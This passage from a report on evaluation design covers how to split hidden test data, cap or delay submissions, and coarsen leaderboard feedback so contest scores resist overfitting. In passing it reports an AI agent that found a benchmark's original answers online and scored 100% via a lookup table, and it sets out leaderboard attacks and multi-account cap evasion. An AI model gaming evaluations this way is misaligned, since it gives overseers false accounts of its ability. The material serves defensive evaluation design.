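The first five were the outliers among the accuracy contests. Three of them had so few items that chance alone could produce a large gap. At 80% accuracy, the typical chance difference between a submission's two scores is 3.9 points with 209 items in each part, and 5.0 points with 90 and 210 items. Averaging over thousands of submissions doesn't remove this difference, because similar submissions fail on the same items and so their scores shift in the same direction. In the small contests the gap also narrowed among the very best entries, where overfitting should have widened it.

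Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items, but call for broader study before treating this as a rule. With 10,000 items split 30/70, the typical difference between public and private scores due to chance falls to about 0.9 points at 80% accuracy.

The brain-recording contest shows a drawback of testing on new people, which is that the organizer needs enough of them to fill both parts. With only a handful in each, a model can perform better on the public people than on the private ones for reasons unrelated to its quality. The safest arrangement is to hold out many new people and assign them randomly to the two parts.

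Splitting doesn't help if the answers to both parts are available elsewhere. In a Kaggle contest on cancer mutations, a team found the test data with its labels on a public website, and the organizers had to add a second stage with new test data. AI agents look for such files too. In a trial by Hambardzumyan and colleagues on questions about financial reports, an agent downloaded the original dataset, built a lookup table from its test answers and scored 100%, compared with 78% for the best published result.

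### A third part for choosing the entry

An agent's search usually depends on scores that the agent computes itself. It sets aside some training data, tests each candidate on it and reports the result. *AIRA2*, the system by Hambardzumyan and colleagues at Meta, takes that job away from the agents. Before the search begins, it shuffles the labeled data from each of 30 past Kaggle contests and divides it once, into three parts:

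- The agents see 80% of the data, with labels, and train on it.
- Another 10% is the feedback set. A separate program scores each candidate on it, and the agents see the score but not the labels.
- The last 10% is the selection set. It picks one candidate after the search ends, and its scores play no part in the search.

The contest's own test data serves as the final set. The system holds out a fifth of the training data and doesn't retrain the chosen model on all the data before submitting it.

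Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured performance by percentile rank, roughly the share of the human leaderboard that the agent beats. With hidden evaluation and eight GPUs, the average rank was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. When the agents scored their own candidates on splits they chose themselves, the average was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, so two more days of searching did not improve the result. The paper attributes gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 to hidden evaluation, but the averages in its results table differ by 15.0 and 19.7.

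A faulty score can ruin a search. In a contest to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, one agent's program stored the true outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect numbers. The function then returned a perfect loss of zero for any predictions. A search that uses such a score keeps the broken candidate as its best forever. Scoring outside the agent prevents this, a benefit unrelated to overfitting.

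### Was it noise or overfitting?

Two results led Hambardzumyan and colleagues to blame noise instead of overfitting. Choosing the final candidate on the feedback set, which had guided the search, did almost as well as choosing it on the untouched selection set. Test performance also kept rising throughout the search.

Comparing the two sets gives good evidence for part of that conclusion. Both are random samples of the same size, so luck affects choices made on either one about equally. If the search had badly overfitted the feedback set, choosing on the selection set should have led to clearly better candidates than choosing on the feedback set, and it didn't.

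The 13 to 18 points are harder to interpret because the version without hidden evaluation differed in several ways at once. Its agents computed the scores themselves, could change the split, could see the labels and had no separate selection set. The comparison can't show how much each difference mattered, but the selection set probably contributed little, since selecting with the feedback set worked almost as well.

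Rising test performance is also weak evidence against overfitting, because a candidate's feedback score can rise faster than its true accuracy while both improve. If overfitting inflates the leading candidates' scores equally, choosing by feedback score will still select a good one. *FML-bench* (2026) measures the inflation more directly by subtracting a candidate's improvement on test data from its improvement on validation data. A positive result suggests overfitting, and a negative one suggests that the test data are harder.

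If the hidden data is split into three parts, an organizer can separate these two effects by subtracting a candidate's selection score from its feedback score. Both sets come from the same random draw, so they should differ in difficulty only by chance. Hambardzumyan and colleagues scored every candidate on all the sets, so this check would need no new runs.

The number of candidates also limits the conclusion. Their estimate of 1 to 20 candidates a day for an agent on a heavy task, multiplied by eight processors and three days, gives 24 to 480 candidates. Lighter tasks allow more. They warn that true overfitting may yet become a problem as agents get more computing power.

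Bertran and colleagues provide independent support at a similar scale. They had one agent search using validation scores and another model summarize the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. A fresh agent given only this note and the training data largely matched the original performance. A note that short can't hold much information specific to the validation items. Together, the two studies are good evidence that an honest search over a few hundred candidates overfits very little when the agent receives only scores.

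### How much agents lose by choosing badly

Even without overfitting, an agent can produce an excellent candidate but submit a worse one. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured this selection gap for five ways of organizing a 24-hour search, using the same language model, GLM 5.2, on 29 past Kaggle contests. The scores below are percentiles on the human leaderboard. The chosen entry has the best validation score reported by the agent, and the best entry has the highest score on the hidden test data.

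| Search method | Chosen entry | Best entry | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.2) |
| Refine the latest attempt | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4 to 2.9) |
| Refine the best attempt so far | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| Balance good and little-tried attempts | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5 to 5.4) |
| Independent attempts (best-of-N) | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3 to 9.6) |

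The best-of-N search and the single long session produced equally good best entries. The five points between their chosen entries came from choosing.

Running agents in parallel had a similar effect. On 14 of the contests, a single session's best entry was at the 69.3rd percentile and its chosen entry at the 66.5th. With three independent sessions on one machine, the best entry rose to 71.8 but the chosen one only to 67.8, and the share of runs that won a medal fell from 55.7% to 52.4%. These differences are within the margin of error. When the three sessions could also message each other, the best entry was at 68.6 and the chosen one at 58.9, a gap of almost ten points.

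Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that the agents' scores aren't comparable. In each independent attempt, the agent designs its own validation split, so a high score may only reflect an easy split. By contrast, a single session can keep the same split for all its candidates. The researchers did not test the hypothesis's main prediction, that the gap grows with the number of different validation methods.

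In one experiment that bears on this hypothesis, they gave every attempt in a 12-hour best-of-N search the same validation split, with the labels hidden. If incomparable scores were the main problem, this should have removed most of the gap, but the gap fell only from 5.4 points to 4.5, and the intervals overlap widely. The chosen entry was no better, scoring 61.6 compared with 62.6 without the shared split. Either the hypothesis explains only part of the gap, or the experiment was too small to show the effect.

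Another experiment in the same series cut the gap to 2.0 points by starting every attempt from one shared baseline program. But the best entry fell from 68.0 to 63.3, and the chosen entry scored 61.2, the lowest in the series. The chosen entry's score is what matters to the entrant, and a search can shrink its selection gap without raising that score, simply by producing fewer good candidates to miss.

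Hidden evaluation improved results by at least 13 points for Hambardzumyan and colleagues but not at all for Brilliantov and colleagues, perhaps because the two studies used the scores differently. *AIRA2* uses scores to steer the search, so later candidates inherit the mistake when a score is wrong. Brilliantov and colleagues' best-of-N search uses the scores only once, at the end. The two studies also used different models and hardware, so this explanation is a guess. Brilliantov and colleagues note that an agent's developer could not use their hidden split in practice, because a person has to prepare it for each task. A contest organizer could, since organizers prepare the data anyway.

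DrivenData, a company that runs data science competitions, saw the same problem when it entered agents in three of its past contests. Clark's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* reports the ranks of each agent's final and best submissions. In a wildlife photo contest with 573 entrants, Claude Opus 4.5 finished 51st, but its best submission would have placed 20th. GPT-5.2 Codex finished 20th, and its best would have placed 11th. In a contest on scoring children's reading exercises, with 37 entrants, Claude finished 33rd and Codex 19th, but their best submissions would have placed 19th and 12th. In the third contest, on flu vaccination, both agents chose their best submission.

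Clark attributes the poor choices to overfitting. In the wildlife contest, Claude had planned to test its models on five splits of the data but used only one. Comparisons on a single split are also noisy, so Clark's rankings are consistent with either overfitting or noise.

All these figures overstate the real loss, because the best entry is partly the luckiest one on the test data. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good candidates and 5,000 items, luck alone put the top one 1.8 points above the average, even though any choice would have had a real loss of zero. An organizer can remove this bias by finding the best candidate on one half of the final set and comparing it with the one the agent chose on the other half.

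### How many items to put in each part

The public share of the test data varies widely across the Kaggle contests that Roelofs and colleagues list. An image-recognition contest used 300 of its 10,000 items, many contests used about 30%, and others used half. The table shows the trade-off for 10,000 hidden items, using the earlier formula for detectable leads with d = 15%.

| Feedback items | Selection items | Final items | Lead detectable in feedback | Lead detectable in final |
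|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 9,000 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 3,000 | none | 7,000 | 1.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 5,000 | none | 5,000 | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 1.7 points | 1.0 points |

Raising the feedback share from 10% to 30% makes the public scores much more useful and the final ranking only 0.1 points less precise. Going from 30% to 50% improves the public scores less and reduces the ranking's precision more. If the organizer wants only two parts, a feedback share near 30% is sensible. A researcher who mainly wants to measure overfitting should make the two parts equal, because that gives the smallest error in the difference between their scores. Bertran and colleagues used equal parts in all eight of their tasks.

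The coin-flip attack would defeat all of these feedback sets. With 1,000 submissions, it would inflate a score by about 29 points on a 1,000-item set and 18 points on a 3,000-item set. The organizer should therefore size the feedback set for honest entrants and rely on the other parts of the hidden data to catch inflated scores.

A selection set protects against such a score and makes the chosen candidate only slightly worse when the search hasn't overfitted. Suppose the organizer has 4,000 items beyond the final set, and an agent produces 1,000 candidates that vary in quality as in the earlier example, where the best was truly 1.8 points above average. Without overfitting, choosing on all 4,000 items yields a candidate 1.2 points above average, while reserving 2,000 of them as a selection set and choosing on those yields one 1.0 above. Averaging each candidate's feedback and selection scores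 would recover most of that 0.2-point loss. But if one candidate has gained 15 points by exploiting the replies, an organizer who chooses on the feedback set will pick it. Its advantage disappears on 2,000 untouched items, where the standard error is 0.9 points.

In a contest, the organizer can run this step for the entrants. Each entrant submits a shortlist, the organizer scores every candidate on the selection set, and only the top one is scored on the final set. Entrants then don't have to guess which of their entries scored well by luck, and they can't gain by nominating many entries for the final ranking.

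The organizer still needs a separate final set, because choosing the top scorer inflates its selection score. If 1,000 equally good candidates compete on 2,000 selection items, the winner will look about 2.9 points better than it is. The selection set also becomes less reliable if the organizer uses it for repeated searches. Announcing which of 1,000 candidates won reveals up to 10 bits about the selection items, so after 100 searches an entrant could learn as much as from 1,000 one-bit replies.

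## Capping and delaying submissions

An organizer can slow overfitting to a hidden test set by returning fewer scores. Most contest platforms set some limit, but similar-looking rules allow very different numbers of scores by the end of a contest.

### Daily, total and timed limits

The most common rule is a daily cap. A Kaggle contest for programs that play the Pokémon card game, which ran from June to August 2026, allowed each team five submissions a day. CrunchDAO's *Resources Limit* sets the same default for contests on its platform. DrivenData sometimes uses a rolling window, such as the limit of three submissions in any seven days discussed in *Urgent*, a forum thread from spring 2026.

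Other organizers cap total submissions over the whole contest. According to a reply in the thread *what is the maximum number of submission per day?* on the research platform Synapse, each team gets five scored submissions in total. The data science platform Zindi limits both daily and total submissions. In *Submission Limits*, the entrant jonanakai (2026) asked why the site allowed 5 submissions a day and 100 overall when the contest page promised 10 and 300. Zindi's staff answered that they had revised the limits a week earlier.

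AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, sets a minimum interval between submissions in its heuristic contests. These contests ask for programs that find good solutions to an optimization problem, and AtCoder scores each program on hidden inputs. The interval was 30 minutes in the 66th contest and five minutes in the 67th. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* also used five minutes and accepted no submissions overnight. IOI 2025's *Contest Rules*, for an international programming olympiad, combine a one-minute interval with a cap of 50 submissions per task.

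The table compares these rules in a hypothetical 90-day contest that returns scores on 5,000 hidden items. The luck column shows how far the top score would exceed 80% if every candidate had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors. The last column shows how much an entrant would gain from the majority vote of coin-flip lists described earlier, in the version with flipping.

| Limit | Most queries in 90 days | Gain from luck | Gain from majority vote |
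|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in total | 5 | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |
| 3 in seven days | 39 | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 1 a day | 90 | 1.4 points | 4.3 points |
| 100 in total | 100 | 1.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 5 a day | 450 | 1.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 1 every 30 minutes | 4,320 | 2.1 points | 27 points |

The cap does little to reduce gains from luck, but it greatly reduces what an entrant can gain by combining the replies. To keep the majority-vote gain below two points, the organizer could allow each entrant only about 20 submissions in the whole contest. A minimum interval between submissions is the weakest of these limits because an agent, unlike a person, can submit around the clock. It still spreads out the load on the scoring server, and in a contest of a few hours it keeps the total number of submissions small.

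None of these gains would carry over to a separate final set. The cap keeps the public scores informative during the contest and stops entrants from choosing a candidate for the wrong reasons.

### Candidates the organizer never sees

A cap limits queries to the hidden data, but an entrant can still build any number of candidates and score them on its own data. When Motoki asked on DrivenData's forum why a contest allowed only three submissions a week, a reply pointed out that entrants could run the test setup locally as often as they liked. The limit was meant to prevent overfitting to the leaderboard.

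An agent may not need the leaderboard. *AgentGA* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that runs coding agents on 16 past Kaggle contests without querying Kaggle during the search. In *TraceML* (2026), by contrast, the instructions tell the agent that grading is local, unlimited and free of any rate limit, and that it should keep improving its score until time runs out. Only computing time then limits the number of queries.

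*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an entrant's local testing under a tight submission cap. In the Kaggle contest, coding agents built on Google's open Gemma 4 models try to fix reported problems in public software projects. A team may submit once a day, and the public leaderboard shows the share of 58 hidden tasks that its agent solved. Nguyen's local test system completes about 250 task attempts an hour on one graphics card. That is enough to test about 100 candidate agents on 58 tasks each in a day, while the organizer scores one.

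The contrast is smaller where candidates take longer to train. The 850 experiments behind the winning Kaggle entry of March 2026 would average 27 a day if spread over the month. A person guided the AI agents that ran the experiments, and NVIDIA describes scoring the experiments by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the labeled data and tests it on the rest.

| Search | Candidates scored locally per day | Queries allowed per day | Local scores per query |
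|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 coding agent (November 2026) | about 100 | 1 | about 100 |
| Telecom churn contest (March 2026) | about 27 | 5 (assumed) | about 5 |
| AIRA2 on heavy tasks, eight processors (2026) | 8 to 160 | 5 (assumed) | 2 to 32 |

A cap on submissions doesn't stop entrants from selecting changes that did well on local data by luck. Nguyen found three changes to the coding agent that improved its score on a set of screening tasks by 1.0 to 6.2 percentage points. An entrant who trusted those results would have submitted all three. Nguyen then tested each change once on new tasks, under a pass rule fixed beforehand. The first two scored slightly worse than the original agent, by 0.35 and 0.39 points. The third gained 4.10 points and may be a real improvement, but the result was too uncertain to pass (a one-sided p-value of 0.0405, where the rule required 0.025).

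This kind of overfitting harms the entrant but doesn't make the organizer's hidden set less reliable. The hidden score is still a fair test of a locally chosen candidate, as long as earlier hidden scores had little influence on the search. Under a tight cap, thousands of local candidates therefore threaten a hidden set much less than thousands of queries would.

### Thirty accounts at ImageNet

A cap works only if the organizer can tell who is submitting. The ImageNet challenge allowed two evaluations a week on its test server. On May 19, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had evaded the limit by creating multiple accounts.

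A longer statement from ImageNet on June 2 identified the group as a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu. Between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of the submissions within five days in March.

According to the organizers, a team could benefit in two ways from testing many slightly different solutions. It could pick the best of a set of very similar solutions and gain a "small but potentially significant advantage" through luck. It could also adapt to the test data by using it to decide which methods to develop further.

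The gain from luck alone was probably small. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of 100,000 images, its measured error rate has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. If 200 such classifiers made independent errors, the top scorer would appear about 0.2 points more accurate than it was, and classifiers with similar errors would gain less. But leading systems in a mature contest can be that close together. The second advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on which research decisions the scores changed.

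The organizers told the Baidu team that its results were not directly comparable with those of others. They were also concerned about later entries that built on those results, so they asked the team not to submit for 12 months. Deleting the extra scores would not have been enough, because the team would still have known what it had learned from them.

The team apologized for exceeding the limit and called it a mistake. Baidu later held an inquiry and dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu. Wu denied that the team had broken any rules and called the cheating allegation baseless (AIwire, 2015).

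The organizers noticed the irregular activity on May 14, more than five months after it began. Thirty accounts could have made about 1,400 submissions in that time without any of them exceeding two a week, so the team used only a fraction of the accounts' capacity. An entrant that spread its submissions evenly would also have been harder to spot than one that made 40 in five days.

### Identity when the entrant is an agent

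Someone at Baidu had to create and manage those accounts, but an agent can do the same work in minutes, and one operator can run many agents that share what they learn. In the coin-flip attack, using 30 accounts multiplies the gain by about √30, or 5.5, as long as the gain is small. With five submissions per account, the gain on 5,000 items rises from 1.0 to 5.5 points.

Some systems built for agents deliberately make new identities easy to get. According to a copy of Kaggle's instructions for an experimental exam for AI agents, an agent registers over the web without a Kaggle account. An agent that registers again receives a new identity, and its past submissions stay under the old one. A cap on submissions per identity would have little effect in such a system.

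EinsteinArena, a platform where agents work on open mathematical problems, requires agents to do some computation for each registration. The server sends a random value, and the agent must find a number that, combined with it, produces a hash (a scrambled fixed-length output) beginning with k zero bits (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*). This takes about 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional bit doubles the work. The people behind the agents do not have to identify themselves.

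That computing requirement discourages someone who wants a million accounts, but an entrant trying to evade a cap may need only 30, which take half an hour at one minute each. EinsteinArena can accept this because it has no hidden data to protect. Its scoring programs are public, agents can run them locally, and a valid mathematical construction stays valid however many attempts preceded it.

Contests with hidden data need to link each entry to a person or an institution. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which accepted entries from September to November 2026, required teams to register by email with each member's name, affiliation and platform accounts. Teams could have up to six members, and each person could join only one team. PokéAgent Challenge's *Official Competition Rules* made using several accounts or identities grounds for immediate disqualification, and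 DrivenData's *Problem description* for a literacy contest also limited each participant to one account.

If a limit applies to each team, six people can get six times as many submissions by entering separately, even when their names are verified. Stanford AIMS therefore also banned teams from sharing code or predictions. On Kaggle, according to a guide by Aralia, a larger team gets no extra daily submissions, and two teams can merge only if their combined submissions comply with the limit. The merger rule stops people from collecting scores as separate teams and then merging to pool them.

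CAR-bench's 2026 contest is looser. It lets one person belong to several teams, but if two of those teams submit substantially overlapping entries, the worse one can't win an award. This prevents two awards for the same method, but the person still sees the extra scores from the additional team.

### Rules on AI use

Some organizers restrict the automated search itself. AtCoder has changed its rules repeatedly as AI tools improved. In June 2025, it banned scripts that generate many candidate programs with generative AI and select among them by score (AtCoder, 2025). It was worried about a "pay-to-win" structure, in which money or computing power decides the result. Entrants could still ask an AI for ideas or have it write code.

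By mid-2026 this distinction had become hard to make. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* reports that some ordinary chat services, given a standard prompt, now repeatedly test and improve a program on their own, so a user could break the rule without knowing it. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* banned generative AI in principle from short heuristic contests from August 29, 2026, with exceptions for translation and approved code completion.

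For long contests, AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* proposed a human-only division and one that allows AI. The two would share a problem and standings but have separate ratings. The AI division would still exclude dedicated systems that automate the cycle of writing, running and improving solutions. In August, AtCoder said the two divisions were still planned but had no date.

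Other contests allow agents. The *Code of Conduct & Rules* for ML Marathon, a 2026 university event on Kaggle, describes coding agents as "allowed and expected" and asks teams to name the tools they used. Stanford AIMS also allows coding assistants and asks for similar disclosure.

In an online contest, an organizer can enforce a cap on submissions more easily than a ban on automated search. The scoring server can reject any submission over the limit, but it can't detect whether a submission was written by a person or a program.

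### Holding back scores until a batch closes

Withholding scores until a batch of candidates closes prevents any score from influencing another candidate in that batch. The entrant is in the same position as someone who chose every candidate in advance.

For 10,000 candidates on 5,000 hidden items, the margins guaranteed at 95% confidence, as calculated earlier, were 3.6 percentage points if the entrant chooses all the candidates in advance and 83 points in the worst case if the entrant gets a one-bit reply to each candidate before choosing the next.

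With several batches, the margin depends on what the organizer releases between them. The coin-flip attack needs only two batches, one for the lists and one for their majority vote, and delaying the replies from a second to a month doesn't reduce its gain.

The theory of adaptive data analysis, which studies what happens when people reuse data after seeing results from it, gives a way to calculate the intermediate cases. Let M be the number of different candidates that the entrant could have submitted, over all possible replies. With N hidden items and an accepted failure probability β, the margin is

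√(ln(2M/β) / (2N))

For a single batch of 10,000 candidates, M is 10,000 and the formula gives 3.6 points. We can also split the same candidates into two batches of 5,000 and compare three ways of replying after the first.

- The organizer returns one bit about each candidate. The entrant then has 5,000 bits, so the second batch could be any of 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ different batches. M becomes enormous and the margin rises to 59 points.
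- The organizer names only the winner of the first batch. There are 5,000 possible winners and so at most 5,000 possible second batches, each with 5,000 candidates. M is about 25 million and the margin is 4.6 points.
- The organizer scores each batch on its own 2,500 items and returns exact scores. The first batch's scores contain no information about the second batch's items. M stays at 10,000 but N is halved, and the margin is 5.1 points.

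The table gives the margins in percentage points for larger numbers of batches, always with 10,000 candidates and 5,000 items in total.

| Batches | Same items, one bit per candidate | Same items, only the winner named | Separate items, exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 59 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 75 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 79 | 8.5 | 11 |
| 100 | 83 | 22 | 36 |

If the organizer releases a reply for every candidate and reuses the same items, batching loses most of its guaranteed benefit at the second batch. If each batch has its own items, the margin grows only with the square root of the number of batches, but honest entrants' scores also become noisier. With ten batches of 500 items each, the standard error for a candidate with 80% accuracy rises from 0.57 points to 1.8. With 100 batches, it rises to 5.7 points, and the scores are nearly useless for comparing good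 candidates.

These margins cover only the candidates in the batches. If an entrant builds one more candidate after seeing the last replies, that candidate counts as another batch.

An organizer can instead delay every reply by a fixed time. With a 24-hour delay, a 90-day contest allows a chain of at most about 90 submissions, each based on the reply to the one before. An agent can make other submissions while it waits, so the organizer also needs a cap to limit the total number of replies.

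### What limits cost honest entrants

Fewer scores make it harder to tell whether a change helped. For the Gemma 4 contest, Nguyen cites outside analyses that put the standard deviation of a single official score near 1.5 tasks out of 58. If one version of an agent truly solves two more tasks than another, the entrant would have to submit each version about five times for that difference to reach two standard errors. That would take about ten days at one submission a day.

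Limiting how often entrants receive scores also makes it harder for them to find bugs. In Nguyen's first local setup, a detail in the model server's name caused the agent software to label tool results differently from the official scorer. The faulty setup solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks in two trials, and the Kaggle setup solved 4 and 4, so the totals did not reveal the problem. Nguyen caught such differences by comparing the exact text sent to the model. In a later experiment with 4,620 runs, four differences of this kind had no detectable effect on the share of tasks solved. The bug may therefore have had little effect, but an entrant relying on one score a day could not have known that.

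A cap can also leave entrants with no submissions because of a simple mistake. In a DrivenData contest, newbeeca used all three submissions after mistaking a contest-wide limit for a daily one (*You have no more submissions remaining before the end of this competition*). Staff recommended the contest's Development Arena for anyone still experimenting. A practice area lets entrants find errors without using up queries to the hidden set.

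Organizers differ on whether a failed submission should count toward the limit. It does on SIGNATE, according to *If an error occurs during the evaluation of my submission*, while the Synapse challenge exempted invalid entries. Exempting invalid prediction files is harmless because the organizer can check their format without using the hidden answers. But if the submission is a program that runs on hidden inputs, an agent could write it to crash only when the data have a certain property. The crash can then reveal something about those inputs, so the organizer should count it as a query.

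A remaining drawback of a tight cap is that it makes private resources more valuable. Nguyen's workstation completed about 250 runs an hour, compared with 35 on the four-processor notebook that Kaggle provides, which also has a weekly time limit. An entrant with the workstation and one with the notebook would each get one official score a day, but the first could run about seven times as many local tests. Private labeled data help in the same way. By the earlier calculation, reliably detecting a one-point improvement takes about 6,000 items even when the candidates are similar, and few entrants can collect that many.

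An organizer can reduce this advantage by supplying computing power. ML Marathon gives each participant about $50 in cloud credits. AtCoder is considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit for each entrant, and a ban on using any other AI during the contest. That would limit how many candidates an AI can generate for an entrant as well as how many the entrant can submit, though AtCoder would still have to detect the use of outside models.

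## Rounding scores, reporting only clear improvements, or returning one bit

An organizer can reveal less in each reply instead of sending fewer replies. The simplest way is to round the score. Under stricter rules, the organizer reports a score only when it clearly beats the previous best, or answers each submission with only yes or no.

### Why rounding hardly slows an attack

Kaggle's five decimals reveal the exact score on a feedback set of 5,000 items. Rounding to whole points would cut the maximum information in each reply from 12.3 bits to 6.7. But over 1,000 replies, this only lowers the guaranteed margin, by Gallego's formula, from 92 points to 68, both too large to be useful.

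The coin-flip attack loses even less. Suppose an entrant submits random lists for 4,000 hidden labels, discards every list the leaderboard shows as exactly 50%, flips those shown below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the remaining lists, including the flipped ones. The table gives the score of the final list, whose true accuracy is always 50%.

| Leaderboard rounds to the nearest | 1,000 lists | 10,000 lists |
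|---|---|---|
| 0.001 points | 65.5% | 89.6% |
| 1 point | 67.4% | 92.3% |
| 2 points | 65.4% | 89.4% |
| 5 points | 52% | 58% |

Rounding to a whole point makes this version of the attack slightly stronger, because it removes from the vote lists that score very close to 50%, which give the entrant almost no information. An entrant with exact scores could discard these lists too. In Blum and Hardt's simulation with scores rounded to 1.6 points, the attack still produced a more biased score than it did under their Ladder rule.

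An entrant with a real model can get around rounding to the nearest 5 points. Suppose the model's score is displayed as 80%. The entrant spoils a few answers at a time until the display drops to 75%, so the actual score is now just below 77.5%. Random changes to the other answers will then tip the display back to 80% or leave it at 75%, depending on whether they helped. The entrant again gets about one bit per submission. Meanwhile, an honest entrant can't see an improvement of two or three points unless it crosses a rounding boundary.

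### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's rule limits how often the displayed score changes. The organizer chooses a step, written η, and then treats each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's score on the feedback set.
2. If it beats the displayed best score by more than η, display the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, display the old best score again.

Here is a short run with a step of one point.

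| Submission | Actual score | Score needed for a change | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 | any | 78 |
| 2 | 78.9 | above 79 | 78 |
| 3 | 79.6 | above 79 | 80 |
| 4 | 80.7 | above 81 | 80 |
| 5 | 79.2 | above 81 | 80 |
| 6 | 81.4 | above 81 | 81 |

The second submission scored 0.6 points higher than the first, but the entrant can't tell it apart from a failure. The fourth beat the third by more than a point, but the reported score didn't change because the third score had been rounded up to 80.

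With a one-point step, the display can change only about 100 times, however many submissions the entrant makes. A list of which submissions changed the display, with the new values, describes everything the entrant has seen. The length of that list in bits grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions, while a record of the scores shown under ordinary scoring grows with k.

A smaller step lets the reported score change more times and so leaks more about the hidden items, but a larger step hides more real progress. Blum and Hardt show that balancing these effects gives a worst-case error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden items. They also prove that no rule can guarantee an error below about √(log k / n), even for candidates chosen in advance.

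The guarantee is weak for test sets of ordinary size. For 5,000 items and 95% confidence, the counting argument works best with a step of about 7 points, which bounds the error at about 20 points for 1,000 submissions and 22 for 10,000. A 7-point step is also too coarse for a practical leaderboard. Lowering the bound to 5 points for 10,000 submissions would take about 410,000 items, compared with about 2,600 if the entrant chose all the candidates in advance. Still, with 5,000 items, going from 1,000 to 10,000 submissions raises the bound by only about 2 points, whereas the margin for unrestricted one-bit replies rises from 26 points to 83.

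The Ladder keeps the displayed best score close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far, but gives no estimate for most of the others. This guarantee is achievable because it covers less than ordinary scoring does. Under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive queries about n hidden items. Allouah and Duchi note that only a new record changes the Ladder's feedback, but their router attack exploited only such records.

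An organizer can run a separate Ladder for each team as long as no one uses several accounts, since someone with thirty accounts would get thirty Ladders. Blum and Hardt's more cautious version keeps one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard and checks a new submission against them from the top down, so it makes no difference who sent it.

### A step that sets itself

Choosing a step before a contest starts is hard, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't need one. The organizer compares each submission's errors with those of the current best, item by item, and computes the standard error of the difference. The displayed score changes only if the improvement exceeds one standard error.

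On 5,000 items, two candidates need a gap of about 0.55 points if they differ on 15% of the items, but only 0.2 points if they differ on 2%. The required gap therefore shrinks as entrants refine similar models, which suits the late stage of a contest, when most changes are small.

No proof supports this version. One standard error corresponds to a significance level of roughly 0.15, so about one in six useless changes would pass even on fresh data. Blum and Hardt describe their use of the significance test as heuristic, because the entrant has adapted to the same items and the rule does not correct for repeated testing.

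It nevertheless held up against their coin-flip attack, even though they gave the attacker a better strategy for this case, which was to vote only with the lists that had set a new record. Random lists rarely do. If every record counted, 1,000 lists would produce about 7.5 records on average and 10,000 lists about 9.8, and the required gap makes records rarer still. The attacker therefore voted with a handful of lists instead of hundreds, and the resulting score was off by no more than chance would explain.

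Blum and Hardt also replayed the submissions from the Kaggle photo-quality contest through this version. In the top ten of the private leaderboard, the 6th and 8th entries swapped places. In the public top ten, the 5th entry fell to 7th and the two below it moved up. They compared the top public submission with each of the next nine on the private data. After a correction for multiple tests, only the 8th and 9th differed significantly from it, so the swaps reflected score differences too small for the data to resolve.

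That test shows that the Ladder would have done little harm to the ranking in a contest with almost no overfitting. It can't show how entrants would have searched under the Ladder, because they chose those submissions after seeing ordinary Kaggle scores.

### Noise against a cleverer attack

The coin-flip attack fails against the Ladder because random lists soon stop beating the best previous score. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes an attack that avoids this problem, but the entrant must already know the answers to some items.

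Suppose the entrant is sure of 2,500 answers out of 5,000. In its first submission, it gets those answers wrong on purpose and answers the other 2,500 items by coin flip. Each later submission corrects another 100 of the known answers, which raises the score by 2 points, and uses new coin flips for those 2,500 items. Nearly every submission beats the record by more than a one-point step, so the leaderboard keeps reporting scores. The entrant subtracts the known answers' contribution from each score to learn how well that set of coin flips did.

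This yields only about 25 useful replies before the known answers run out, and a majority vote of 25 lists would gain less than 2 points overall. A smaller step allows more replies. Hardt uses the idea to prove that no rule that publishes scores close to the actual ones can beat the n^(−1/3) rate. This covers both versions of the Ladder, and Hardt notes that the one without a fixed step is more exposed because it reveals more.

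Hardt's answer is to add random noise to both the submission's score and the threshold it has to exceed. If the noisy score exceeds the noisy threshold, the organizer publishes the score with fresh noise and draws new noise for the threshold. The analysis relies on differential privacy, a method of choosing noise so that replacing any one hidden item would barely change the probability of any reply. A submission built from such replies can't depend much on the particular items in the set.

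With this change, the error shrinks like n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithms. To halve it, an organizer needs about 5.7 times as many items, compared with eight times as many at the plain Ladder's rate and four times as many at the ideal rate of n^(−1/2). Hardt conjectures that the ideal rate is possible, but shows that any improvement on n^(−0.4) would also improve on the best known results for answering adaptive queries in general.

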